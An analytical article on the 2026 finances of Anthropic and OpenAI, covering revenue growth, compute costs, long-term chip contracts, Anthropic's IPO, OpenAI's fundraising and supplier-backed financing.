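Before SpaceX renamed it, Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model by modifying Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If investors were right that Cursor was one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, a business that had provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue acquired a cheaper alternative within about a year. Anthropic's sales still rose roughly twelvefold over the year to September. So a big customer with an alternative is not enough to stop growth while demand is rising this fast, though the alternative gives that customer a strong position in price negotiations.

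Open-weight models are also getting better. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies host it in the United States, which eases some customers' worries about sending data to China. In December Amazon, an investor in both labs, released its own open model, Ergo. The labs can still charge more for difficult work as long as their models are clearly better at it. Businesses have less reason to pay extra for routine tasks, which an older or cheaper model may do well enough.

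### Whether AI pays off for customers

Customers' ability to leave matters most if they think they are wasting their money. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said their cost savings from AI had been disappointing. Sam Altman called corporate concern about the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

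Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Axios published that article, and rose another 47% in the next. So revenue can grow very fast despite this kind of disappointment. This may be partly because companies buy AI for other purposes, such as writing software faster, and don't expect their total costs to fall.

Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports more encouraging figures from a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. It found that 78% planned to spend more on AI and 63% were spending a tenth or less of their technology budget on it, which leaves room for growth. But the 78% figure counts a planned 20% increase the same as a tenfold one, and OpenAI's 2027 forecast needs revenue to triple.

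Surveys of ordinary companies may also be a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue. Fewer than 12,000 customers provide almost three quarters of it, so decisions by a few hundred heavy users matter more than the average company's opinion. Uber was presumably one of the heavier users, so its executives' doubts in the spring were more worrying than a typical survey answer. But Anthropic's later results show that increased spending by other customers outweighed any cuts.

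### Forecasts that proved too low, and too high

The companies' own forecasts have been far off, some too high and others too low. Anthropic's have mostly been too low. In a December 2025 interview, cited by Fortune (2026) in June, Dario Amodei said Anthropic's revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year and called that "maybe even the most likely world". Its revenue passed OpenAI's about six months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives the forecasts that Anthropic made to investors in the spring, and Augment adds the profit figures.

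| Company | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 revenue between $20bn and $50bn | $33.2bn in nine months; about $53bn for the year if sales stay at October's level |
| Anthropic | $10.9bn of revenue and $559m of operating profit in Q2 2026 | $11.6bn and $974m |
| Anthropic | Run rate above $50bn by the end of July 2026 | Above $65bn in July |
| Anthropic | No full-year profit before 2028 | Still open; operating loss of $1.3bn in the first nine months of 2026 |
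| OpenAI | $12.7bn of revenue in 2025 | About $13bn |
| OpenAI | A billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | 900 million in February 2026; more than a billion by August |
| OpenAI | About $30bn of revenue in 2026 | Now expects $35bn |
| OpenAI | Run rate of at least $70bn by the end of 2026 | About $50bn at the end of November |

Anthropic's forecasting record is a weaker guide to the future than it looks. The company made most of its forecasts just before or during a burst of growth that surprised nearly everyone, so almost any sensible forecast would have been too low. Nobody has been able to compare its forecasts with results during a long slowdown. Anthropic did warn investors in the spring that later quarters might not be profitable, and it had an operating loss in the third quarter.

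The size of the errors should also worry anyone planning to spend money years ahead. The top of Amodei's range for 2026 was two and a half times the bottom, and Anthropic will probably still finish above the range. If the company could be that wrong about the following year, its projection for 2028 could easily be off by half in either direction.

OpenAI has done better on annual revenue than on targets within the year. It slightly beat its 2025 revenue target and will probably beat its earlier 2026 forecast by about $5 billion, despite missing monthly targets in the spring and having a flat autumn. But it now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about $20 billion more than it had forecast.

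## Whether computing costs will fall relative to revenue

If OpenAI beats its revenue forecast and still burns so much extra cash, it must be spending roughly $25 billion more in 2026 than it planned. Defenders of the commitments instead expect compute to take a smaller share of revenue as the companies grow. This has already happened at Anthropic, though the share may rise again over the winter. The evidence for OpenAI is mixed.

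### Where the money goes

For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a little over $104 in operating costs, which resulted in an operating loss. It spent just under $15 on serving customers and just under $60 on research, probably at least two thirds of it on compute. The remaining $30 or so covered everything else, including sales staff and administration.

Anthropic's 85% gross margin, the subject of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, leaves out the cost of research. Counting all $8.9 billion of its compute as a cost of sales gives a margin of 45%, close to PitchBook's earlier estimate, so PitchBook's figure and the 85% may differ mainly in how they treat research. The lower margin is more useful for judging solvency, because Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whether it uses their chips to serve customers or train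 models.

Anthropic tracks a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown. The closest source is its leaked 2025 accounts, which show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and about 81% of the cost of revenue going to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For the third quarter of 2026, only totals are available. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that the Financial Times reported.

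| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | $13.1bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating costs | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | $34.0bn | $23.5bn |
| Operating loss | $0.7bn | $0.6bn | $20.9bn | $13.5bn |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $1.04 | $1.03 | $2.60 | $2.35 |

OpenAI's costs have fallen relative to revenue, but slowly, and its loss is still growing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the adjusted loss for the second quarter at $10.1 billion, which was 150% of revenue according to 金融界. The loss fell to 109% of revenue in the third quarter. By these figures, adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for each extra dollar it earned. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter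 as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal as saying the company "remains far off from profitability".

To meet the 2027 forecasts of revenue and cash burn that Dina reports, OpenAI would have to do better. The forecasts imply that its total cash spending will rise from about $80 billion to $145 billion, or by 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. This is possible, since Anthropic's costs rose by about as much per extra dollar in the third quarter, but OpenAI would have to keep it up for a whole year.

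OpenAI's revenue may be falling relative to its compute spending. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its revenue was $13 billion. If it spends the $50 billion that Greg Brockman expected for 2026, it will earn about 70 cents per dollar of compute, down from 82 cents. That is close to Anthropic's ratio at the end of 2025, just before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

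### Why Anthropic swung to a loss

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the swing "primarily" to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of donation charges.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | +$5.4bn |
| Costs before share-based pay and donation charges | $9.4bn | $14.5bn | +$5.1bn |
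| Share-based pay and donation charges | $1.2bn | $3.1bn | +$1.9bn |
| Operating result | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$1.5bn |

(The figures are rounded, and the second and third rows come from subtracting the company's adjusted results.)

Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The charges used no cash, so they don't make it harder to pay for compute.

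The short-term compute explains why profit barely rose on an extra $5.4 billion of revenue. According to Nolan, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because of this compute. Anthropic used the computing power it got for the $5.0 billion to serve customers or train models, so only what it paid above the long-term price was wasted. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, calls the $5.0 billion a charge, which misleadingly suggests a one-off penalty.

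Anthropic hasn't said how much that was. If its margin had stayed at 19%, it would have made about $700 million more. A premium of about 16% on the short-term compute would account for all of the difference.

Falling prices also lowered the margin. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. If customers would have used just as much at the old prices, these reductions explain about three of the four percentage points by which the margin fell. They probably explain less, because lower prices tend to encourage use.

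The real premium may be well above 16%. In May, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic was paying SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for one whole data centre and part of another, possibly at "a large price premium". At the end of 2025, the two sites had computing power equivalent to about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If Anthropic had rented all of it for $15 billion, it would have paid about $27,000 a year per H100. OpenAI paid about $15,000 on average in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of its chips and spending. The comparison is rough because the second site was still growing, so Anthropic may have received more chips than the 2025 figure suggests.

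### Whether long-term contracts will be cheaper

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher. Anthropic says that Anthropic Direct, its programme for leasing chips itself, will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity. This is plausible because chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, and a company that leases them directly no longer pays a cloud company's profit on them. Forlini quotes Anthropic as expecting "long-term economic advantages", but Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the saving.

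The saving will also come late. Unless sales grow quickly over the winter, compute will take a larger share of revenue before it takes a smaller one. At the full rate due from December, SpaceX's compute will cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly double what it spent on all short-term compute in the third quarter. If sales stayed at October's level, SpaceX alone would take about 46% of revenue in the first quarter of 2027, close to the 48% that all of Anthropic's compute took in the second quarter of 2026.

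Anthropic could give SpaceX notice from January, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic could then leave before its replacement capacity arrives. That would save money, but Anthropic would lose chips it needs to serve customers.

A long contract also fixes the price of chips that will soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. After four years at that pace, a competitor buying new chips would get the same computing power for about 35% of the price. The 2026 shortage has hidden this effect by raising the hourly price of renting a chip. The long contracts will look cheap if the shortage lasts but expensive if it ends, which is most likely to happen if demand for AI disappoints.

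The advantage of short-term compute is that the buyer can stop paying for it. Suppose long-term capacity costs $100 and short-term capacity costs $130, but a lab buys short-term capacity only if it needs it. The long-term contract is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the capacity is above 77%. Anthropic's executives presumably think the chance is higher than that. If they are wrong, their long-term contracts will increase total spending despite the lower unit cost.

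### Models that make money at a company that doesn't

Amodei's example of a profitable model at a loss-making company covered only one model. Extending it to several generations of models shows why investors accept the losses and what would happen if growth stopped.

Suppose a lab trains one model a year, and each costs three times as much to train as the last. In the year after its training, each model brings in three times its training cost in revenue and costs as much to run as it did to train.

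| Year | Model on sale | Revenue | Cost of running it | Cost of training the next one | Lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $0 | $0 | $1bn (A) | −$1bn |
| 2 | A | $3bn | $1bn | $3bn (B) | −$1bn |
| 3 | B | $9bn | $3bn | $9bn (C) | −$3bn |
| 4 | C | $27bn | $9bn | $27bn (D) | −$9bn |

Model A makes a profit of $1 billion over its life, B makes $3 billion and C makes $9 billion. Each brings in twice what it cost to train. Yet the lab loses money every year, and its losses total $14 billion by the end of year 4. An investor who expects model D to bring in $81 billion would be willing to cover those losses.

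Now suppose that demand stops growing and D brings in only $27 billion, the same as C. D cost $27 billion to train and costs $9 billion to run, so it loses $9 billion over its life. The lab's profit or loss in year 5 depends on how much it spends on model E. If it goes ahead with the planned $81 billion, it loses $63 billion. If it spends $27 billion again, it loses $9 billion. If it trains nothing, it makes $18 billion.

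Whether an AI company can become profitable by training less, as the last option suggests, depends on how much compute it has already committed to buy. The lab had expected to need $108 billion of compute in year 5, $27 billion to run D and $81 billion to train E. If it had signed take-or-pay contracts for all of that compute, it would lose $81 billion whether it trained E or not. Even if it had signed for only half, it would lose at least $27 billion.

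Anthropic's accounts suggest that its recent models have earned back their costs. Models no more than six months old brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter, based on the 80% share of revenue that *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) also reports. At an 85% gross margin, those models earned about $11.5 billion after the cost of serving customers, more than the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on all research in the first half of the year. The margin was probably lower in the third quarter because of the short-term compute, but even at 70% the models would have almost covered that research spending in three months.

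This result depends heavily on growth. If revenue had stayed at its first-quarter level of $4.7 billion, the same calculation gives about $3.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic would then have needed nine months to earn back its research spending, and by then customers would have moved on to newer models. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay for its compute if demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearly saturated.

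OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed for this calculation. But since its revenue doesn't cover its compute bill, it can't be recovering its research costs as quickly as Anthropic.

### Where savings could come from

Anthropic's biggest saving so far has been in the cost of serving customers. Kahn reports that this cost rose 135% in a year while revenue rose about 1,300%, which means it fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents.

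Some of the fall must come from better software and chips, and some from customers paying more for better models. Fuller use of the chips probably helped too. A lab that pays $100 for chips spends $2.50 per percentage point of use if it uses them 40% of the time, and $1.25 if it uses them 80% of the time. Fast growth puts more of the chips a company has already paid for to use, but a slump would leave them idle again, so some of Anthropic's efficiency might disappear just when it needed to cut costs.

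Anthropic also can't repeat this saving, because even if serving customers cost nothing, it would save only another $15 of every $100 of revenue. More efficient inference would help mainly by freeing chips to serve customers Anthropic now turns away or limits. That is valuable when chips are scarce, but not if customers are leaving.

Custom chips could lower the cost of research as well as inference. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that decides which work to run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, or chips from Nvidia and AMD. The software lets Anthropic send each job to the cheapest suitable chip and depend less on any one supplier. But Anthropic has signed contracts with several of those suppliers that require minimum spending. If it moved work from Amazon's chips to Google's to save money, it might still owe Amazon for any shortfall below its minimum.

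OpenAI hopes advertising will bring in high-margin revenue. Answering a free user's question costs the same with or without an advertisement, so nearly all of the revenue should be profit after sales costs. Landymore reports that advertising had a run rate of $1 billion in August. By December it had tripled to $3 billion. Even if all of that revenue were profit, it would cover only about 6% of the third-quarter operating loss. Advertising revenue would have to come close to OpenAI's 2030 target to pay for much compute.

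Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 金融界, and they are more likely than consumers to pay by usage. That should help margins, since heavier use brings in more money. The same article reports that OpenAI lowered the price of its latest model to attract more businesses.

### Falling prices and larger models

Anthropic's $600 million of price reductions came to about 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Four such quarters in a row would lower its prices by about 13%, much less than the 30% to 50% annual fall in inference prices given in the Fortune essay on betting against AI shares. Anthropic has so far avoided most of that fall because its customers keep moving to better models, which they will pay more for.

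If Anthropic had to match falling prices in the wider market, better chips alone wouldn't protect its margins. A 30% gain in cost-effectiveness lowers the cost of the same work by about 23%. If prices fell 30% a year, Anthropic would have to cut the remaining cost by 9% a year through software. If they fell 50% a year, it would have to cut the remaining cost by 35%. Only new chips bring the hardware savings, and the leases Anthropic has signed for existing chips run for five years.

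The larger problem is training. If a company's computing power grows fourfold each year while chips improve by 30%, its compute spending has to roughly triple. OpenAI's spending has grown at about that rate, from $16 billion to an expected $50 billion. Compute will take up a growing share of revenue unless revenue also at least triples. Anthropic's revenue was on course to rise more than elevenfold in 2026, far more than it needed, while OpenAI's was up about 2.7 times, slightly too little.

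Neither company forecasts that its revenue will grow faster for long than its compute spending has been growing. OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027. Anthropic's projected 2028 revenue is less than four times its likely 2026 revenue, which means it would less than double each year on average. For computing costs to fall relative to revenue, both companies' compute spending will have to grow much more slowly than it has.

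Anthropic's signed contracts suggest that compute probably won't take a smaller share of its revenue than it does now, if revenue matches the company's projection. The average annual payment under these contracts from late 2027 is about 60% of the revenue Anthropic projects for 2028, while compute took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the first uses payments and the second uses accounting costs. Payments in 2028 may also be below the average, but Anthropic will sign more contracts by then. The share would fall only if revenue beat the projection and Anthropic held back on new compute.

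Cutting research spending would be hard while rivals keep training models. Deutscher reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to build better AI, the company will be reluctant to spend less on research, even in a bad year.

OpenAI doesn't expect its costs to fall below its revenue soon. Dina reports that OpenAI's July presentation projected burning $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, more than OpenAI now expects to burn in either 2026 or 2027. If the July total still holds, the average for 2028 to 2030 would be even higher.

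### How much the companies could cut

Anthropic spent $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026, including about $8.9 billion on compute. About $2.3 billion more was share-based pay and other non-cash costs that its adjusted results exclude. The remaining $5.8 billion, about a third, covered salaries, marketing and other running costs. Halving that would have saved about $2.9 billion but meant losing many staff.

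Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill in 2026 included $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which it could presumably have given up within months. But it is now replacing such capacity with long contracts. Deutscher puts its purchase commitments in the third quarter at about $314 billion, nearly six times their level at the start of the year. Tully counted $630 billion of infrastructure deals in Anthropic's October filing and estimates that it can't cancel 70% of them by value.

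Minimum payments for chips limit what Anthropic would save by cutting research. If it stopped a training run tomorrow, it would still owe them. It could use the chips to serve customers, if it had enough customers, or try to rent them to someone else. It could also decide not to order more. Epoch AI points out that a company can keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute, so Anthropic could stop increasing its orders without ending research. But ordering less in 2027 would mostly lower its bills in 2028 and later.

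OpenAI has less room, because it can't break even by cutting costs other than compute. If it spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, that leaves about $30 billion of its cash spending for everything else. Halving that $30 billion would still leave OpenAI burning about $30 billion a year, and eliminating it would leave it burning about $15 billion, because its revenue of $35 billion doesn't cover the compute. To break even, it has to earn more from its compute or use less of it, and its largest contract, with Oracle, will add to its compute costs from 2027.

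## Whether investors, lenders and suppliers will cover the gap

OpenAI will need outside money for several more years, and Anthropic will need it too if its revenue doesn't grow enough to cover the payments due from late 2027. Both companies asked investors for money in the autumn of 2026, with very different results.

### What Anthropic raised by going public

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on 19 November. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the amount raised at $81.3 billion, but later reports gave totals above $100 billion. The smaller figure excludes the 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale bought under an option, and the shares that seven chip and cloud companies bought directly from Anthropic at the same price. Anthropic (2026) published the final amounts when the sale closed.

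| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original offering | $81.3bn |
| Extra shares taken by the banks | $12.2bn |
| Private sale to seven chip and cloud companies | $26.0bn |
| Total | $119.5bn |
| Part that went to existing shareholders | $2.0bn |
| Part that Anthropic keeps after fees | About $117bn |

Existing shareholders received less than 2% of the total. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the founders were selling $1.75 billion of shares, which would be most of what existing shareholders received.

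*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that some of the $117 billion replaces money Anthropic had already lined up. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, so Anthropic can now request up to $10 billion more from it, down from $20 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards its earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion. That leaves about $104.5 billion of new money.

Turning those promises into cash still makes Anthropic safer, because the promises had conditions. Google could have deferred some of its funding if Anthropic had missed revenue targets, and AMD had promised to invest only as its chips reached delivery milestones.

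Adding $117 billion to the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available on 30 September gives about $264 billion, ignoring what it has earned and spent since. That is nearly four times the commitments due in the first 12 months and about 58% of what it has agreed to pay by the end of 2030.

Dina reports that investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer. Even so, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell close to $83 a day later before closing at $88.91.

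Anthropic gets nothing when investors trade its shares with each other, but the share price affects how much of the company it would give up to raise more money. If it sold $50 billion of new shares, the buyers would get about 3% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion before the sale, or about 14% at $300 billion. A company can keep selling shares while its price falls, but existing owners give up a larger share each time to raise the same amount, and buyers start to worry about the next sale.

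### How much of OpenAI's March money has arrived

Investors promised the $122 billion that OpenAI announced in March 2026 but didn't pay it all at once. SoftBank agreed to pay its $30 billion in three equal instalments, in April, July and October. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information had reported in February that going public could be one of them.

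OpenAI hasn't published how much it has received. Where's Your Ed At put the amount at $50 billion or more by midyear, and SoftBank's October instalment would have raised that to at least $60 billion. If Amazon still hasn't paid the $35 billion, OpenAI can have received at most $87 billion.

OpenAI has since put off its listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If Amazon's second payment does depend on the listing, that money will come later too.

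### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) attributes the cut to investors who reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the first instalment in early November. At the start of December OpenAI was still seeking the other $9 billion and had given investors more time to commit.

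Faisal relays a Financial Times account that cites six people familiar with the fundraising. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

This is the best evidence so far for the critics' claim that investors pull back when growth slows. OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November, and it had more trouble raising money. But investors were already reducing their commitments in October, before outsiders knew about the stall. The fall in AI shares may have mattered more than the stall.

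The dispute is also about price. The $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and investors who reject it might still buy at $900 billion. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI's owners would give up less than 2% of the company at $1.25 trillion and about 3% at half that valuation, so they could accept less. OpenAI has other reasons to resist a lower price, which would hurt employees who hold shares and make it harder to ask for a high price when the company goes public.

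OpenAI may not be able to hold out for long, because $11 billion would last about three months at this year's expected rate of cash burn.

### Borrowing without a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies. Many pension funds and insurers hold mostly highly rated debt, and regulators often make insurers set aside more capital against riskier loans. OpenAI therefore has fewer potential lenders, and they must judge the risk themselves from its short financial history.

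The interest rate a lender must charge rises quickly with the risk of default. Suppose a safe loan pays 4% a year, and a lender thinks an AI company has a 4% chance of defaulting within the year, in which case the lender would get back 30 cents on the dollar. The lender must charge about 7.1% to earn as much on average as it would from the safe loan. If the chance of default is 8%, it must charge about 10.4%. Most lenders would want more than that, because nobody knows the true chance of default.

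Neither company has borrowed much from ordinary lenders in its own name. AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility* relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was about to expand its revolving credit line to $15 billion. A revolving line lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again. The full amount would cover about two and a half months of Anthropic's first year's commitments.

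Anthropic's much larger convertible notes are becoming shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and valued that investment at roughly $74 billion in April, including $42.2 billion of notes. Zinner writes that Amazon's notes converted when Anthropic went public, so Anthropic won't have to repay them.

Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility. Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing, but Anthropic's heaviest payments run until the end of 2030, so it can't rely on the facility for all of them.

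OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion. The Financial Times estimated in November 2025 that partners such as Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave had taken on or were arranging about $100 billion of debt connected with their OpenAI deals. OpenAI doesn't owe that money, but repayment of much of it depends on OpenAI paying its bills.

### How a supplier helps its customer borrow

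Anthropic's first big chip lease gives the clearest view of how vendor financing works. Epoch AI traced the steps:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease Google-designed chips for five years. Together they need more than a gigawatt of power.
2. A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. The vehicle draws the loans in about 16 stages, buys racks of chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic.
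4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers what the lenders it protects are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them upfront, and Broadcom sells its products without lending the purchase price.

Broadcom's promise applies to $30 billion of the debt, of which $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The other $24 billion pays 5.75%. At the 8.5% that unprotected lenders get, it would cost another $660 million a year in interest once the vehicle had drawn all the money. Epoch AI treats that difference as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth.

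The $4.5 billion of unprotected loans is the best evidence of whether investors trust Anthropic itself. Investors lent about 13% of the money without protection, at an interest rate more than two percentage points higher than on the rest. So lenders will take on Anthropic's credit risk, but this deal is little evidence of whether they would do so for the whole $34.5 billion.

A second, larger deal followed on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed its S-1. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new vehicle will borrow to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom is providing what it calls residual value support, generally a promise that the equipment will be worth at least a set amount. The support matches the part of the debt that has first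 claim on the chips, but the announcement doesn't include the size of that part.

The banks committed the $63 billion in the same week that OpenAI cut its fundraising target, which is strong evidence that lenders hadn't abandoned the industry. But the deal had Broadcom's support. Banks also often sell such loans to other investors, so the price those investors ask will be a better measure of their confidence.

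Google has a similar role in the five data centres being built for Anthropic. Their owners will rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. For one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, a much higher rate than most of Broadcom's protected lenders receive. Google's support there starts only when the lease does, so lenders still bear the risk that construction runs late. In return, TeraWulf gave Google the right to buy some of its shares.

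OpenAI has gained less from its suppliers' support. Nvidia reportedly backed the financing of an OpenAI data centre, then reduced its backing. In September 2025, Nvidia also signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it built data centres, but it invested $30 billion in the March round instead. Suppliers are bound by the guarantees they have already signed but can refuse to give more, and OpenAI needs new money for several more years.

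### Broadcom's loans for the rent

Broadcom has given Anthropic a credit line of up to $42 billion for rent on leased equipment. When rent falls due each quarter, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with these notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

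The full $42 billion that Broadcom would lend Anthropic would cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion of chip rent, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before it went public. Since then it has had plenty of cash, so it has little reason to borrow at 9%.

Anthropic might have trouble using the facility when it is short of cash, which is when it would need it most. KSL reports that Anthropic has warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and also limit its use of the notes to pay. Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, and may have to add more. Broadcom's loans could help Anthropic through a few slow quarters, but they offer little protection in a serious crisis.

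### When a circular deal hides weak demand

Critics call it circular when a supplier invests in one of its own customers, because the customer can spend the money on the supplier's products.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. But the $10 billion was its own money, so overall it has spent $4 billion in cash and owns some shares in the lab. If the lab then earns enough from its customers to buy the next batch itself, the shares are valuable and the demand was real. If it can buy more chips only when the chip maker invests again, the reported sales are very weak evidence of demand.

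Supplier credit is common in many industries. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines find finance. This works because drivers and airlines repay with money that doesn't come from the supplier. In the late 1990s Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to new phone companies that bought from it. Many of them never found enough customers and failed when the telecom boom ended, and Lucent lost both the sales and much of the money it had lent.

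Anthropic looks more like the airlines. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, so it could pay its compute suppliers from revenue alone. This evidence is a little weaker because some of its customers are AI start-ups that also rely on investors' money. OpenAI's revenue covers only about 70% of its compute bill. Most of its orders therefore reflect real demand from users, but its suppliers are selling it more compute than those users currently pay for.

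OpenAI also gets more of its funding from suppliers than Anthropic does. Amazon and Nvidia promised up to $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion in funding in March, about two thirds. Chip and cloud companies bought only 22% of the shares in Anthropic's flotation, and they paid the same price as the pension funds and private investors who bought the rest. A price set with outside buyers is harder to inflate than one agreed between a company and its suppliers.

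When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, a supplier that invests in a lab mostly gains a larger share of orders that somebody would have placed anyway. If chip rental prices began to fall while suppliers lent more to their customers, that would be a clear sign that credit was propping up sales.

A supplier that lends at an unusually low rate is giving a hidden discount, so its reported sales overstate what the customer was willing to pay. Broadcom's 9% rate is higher than the 8.5% that outside lenders accepted without protection, and its notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so the loan looks like ordinary commercial credit. The guarantees are harder for outsiders to judge because Broadcom hasn't published what it charges for them.

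Even a sound deal can leave a supplier too dependent on one customer. KSL reports that Anthropic will probably become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, when Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue. The promised notes and the first guarantee expose Broadcom to as much as $71 billion, not counting the second vehicle. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose its largest compute customer just as lenders asked it to honour its promises. Anthropic has acknowledged that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest". Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co called the wider pattern "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

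### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) examined the same problem across the whole financial system and described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the total potential exposure of six companies at just over $4 trillion. The six are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and all but Meta are among the largest suppliers of Anthropic or OpenAI.

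That total combines debts with promises that don't appear on balance sheets, such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. The companies will pay most of it out of normal business, so it is not a forecast of losses. The Bank was concerned that companies have become so closely linked that trouble at one could spread to others.

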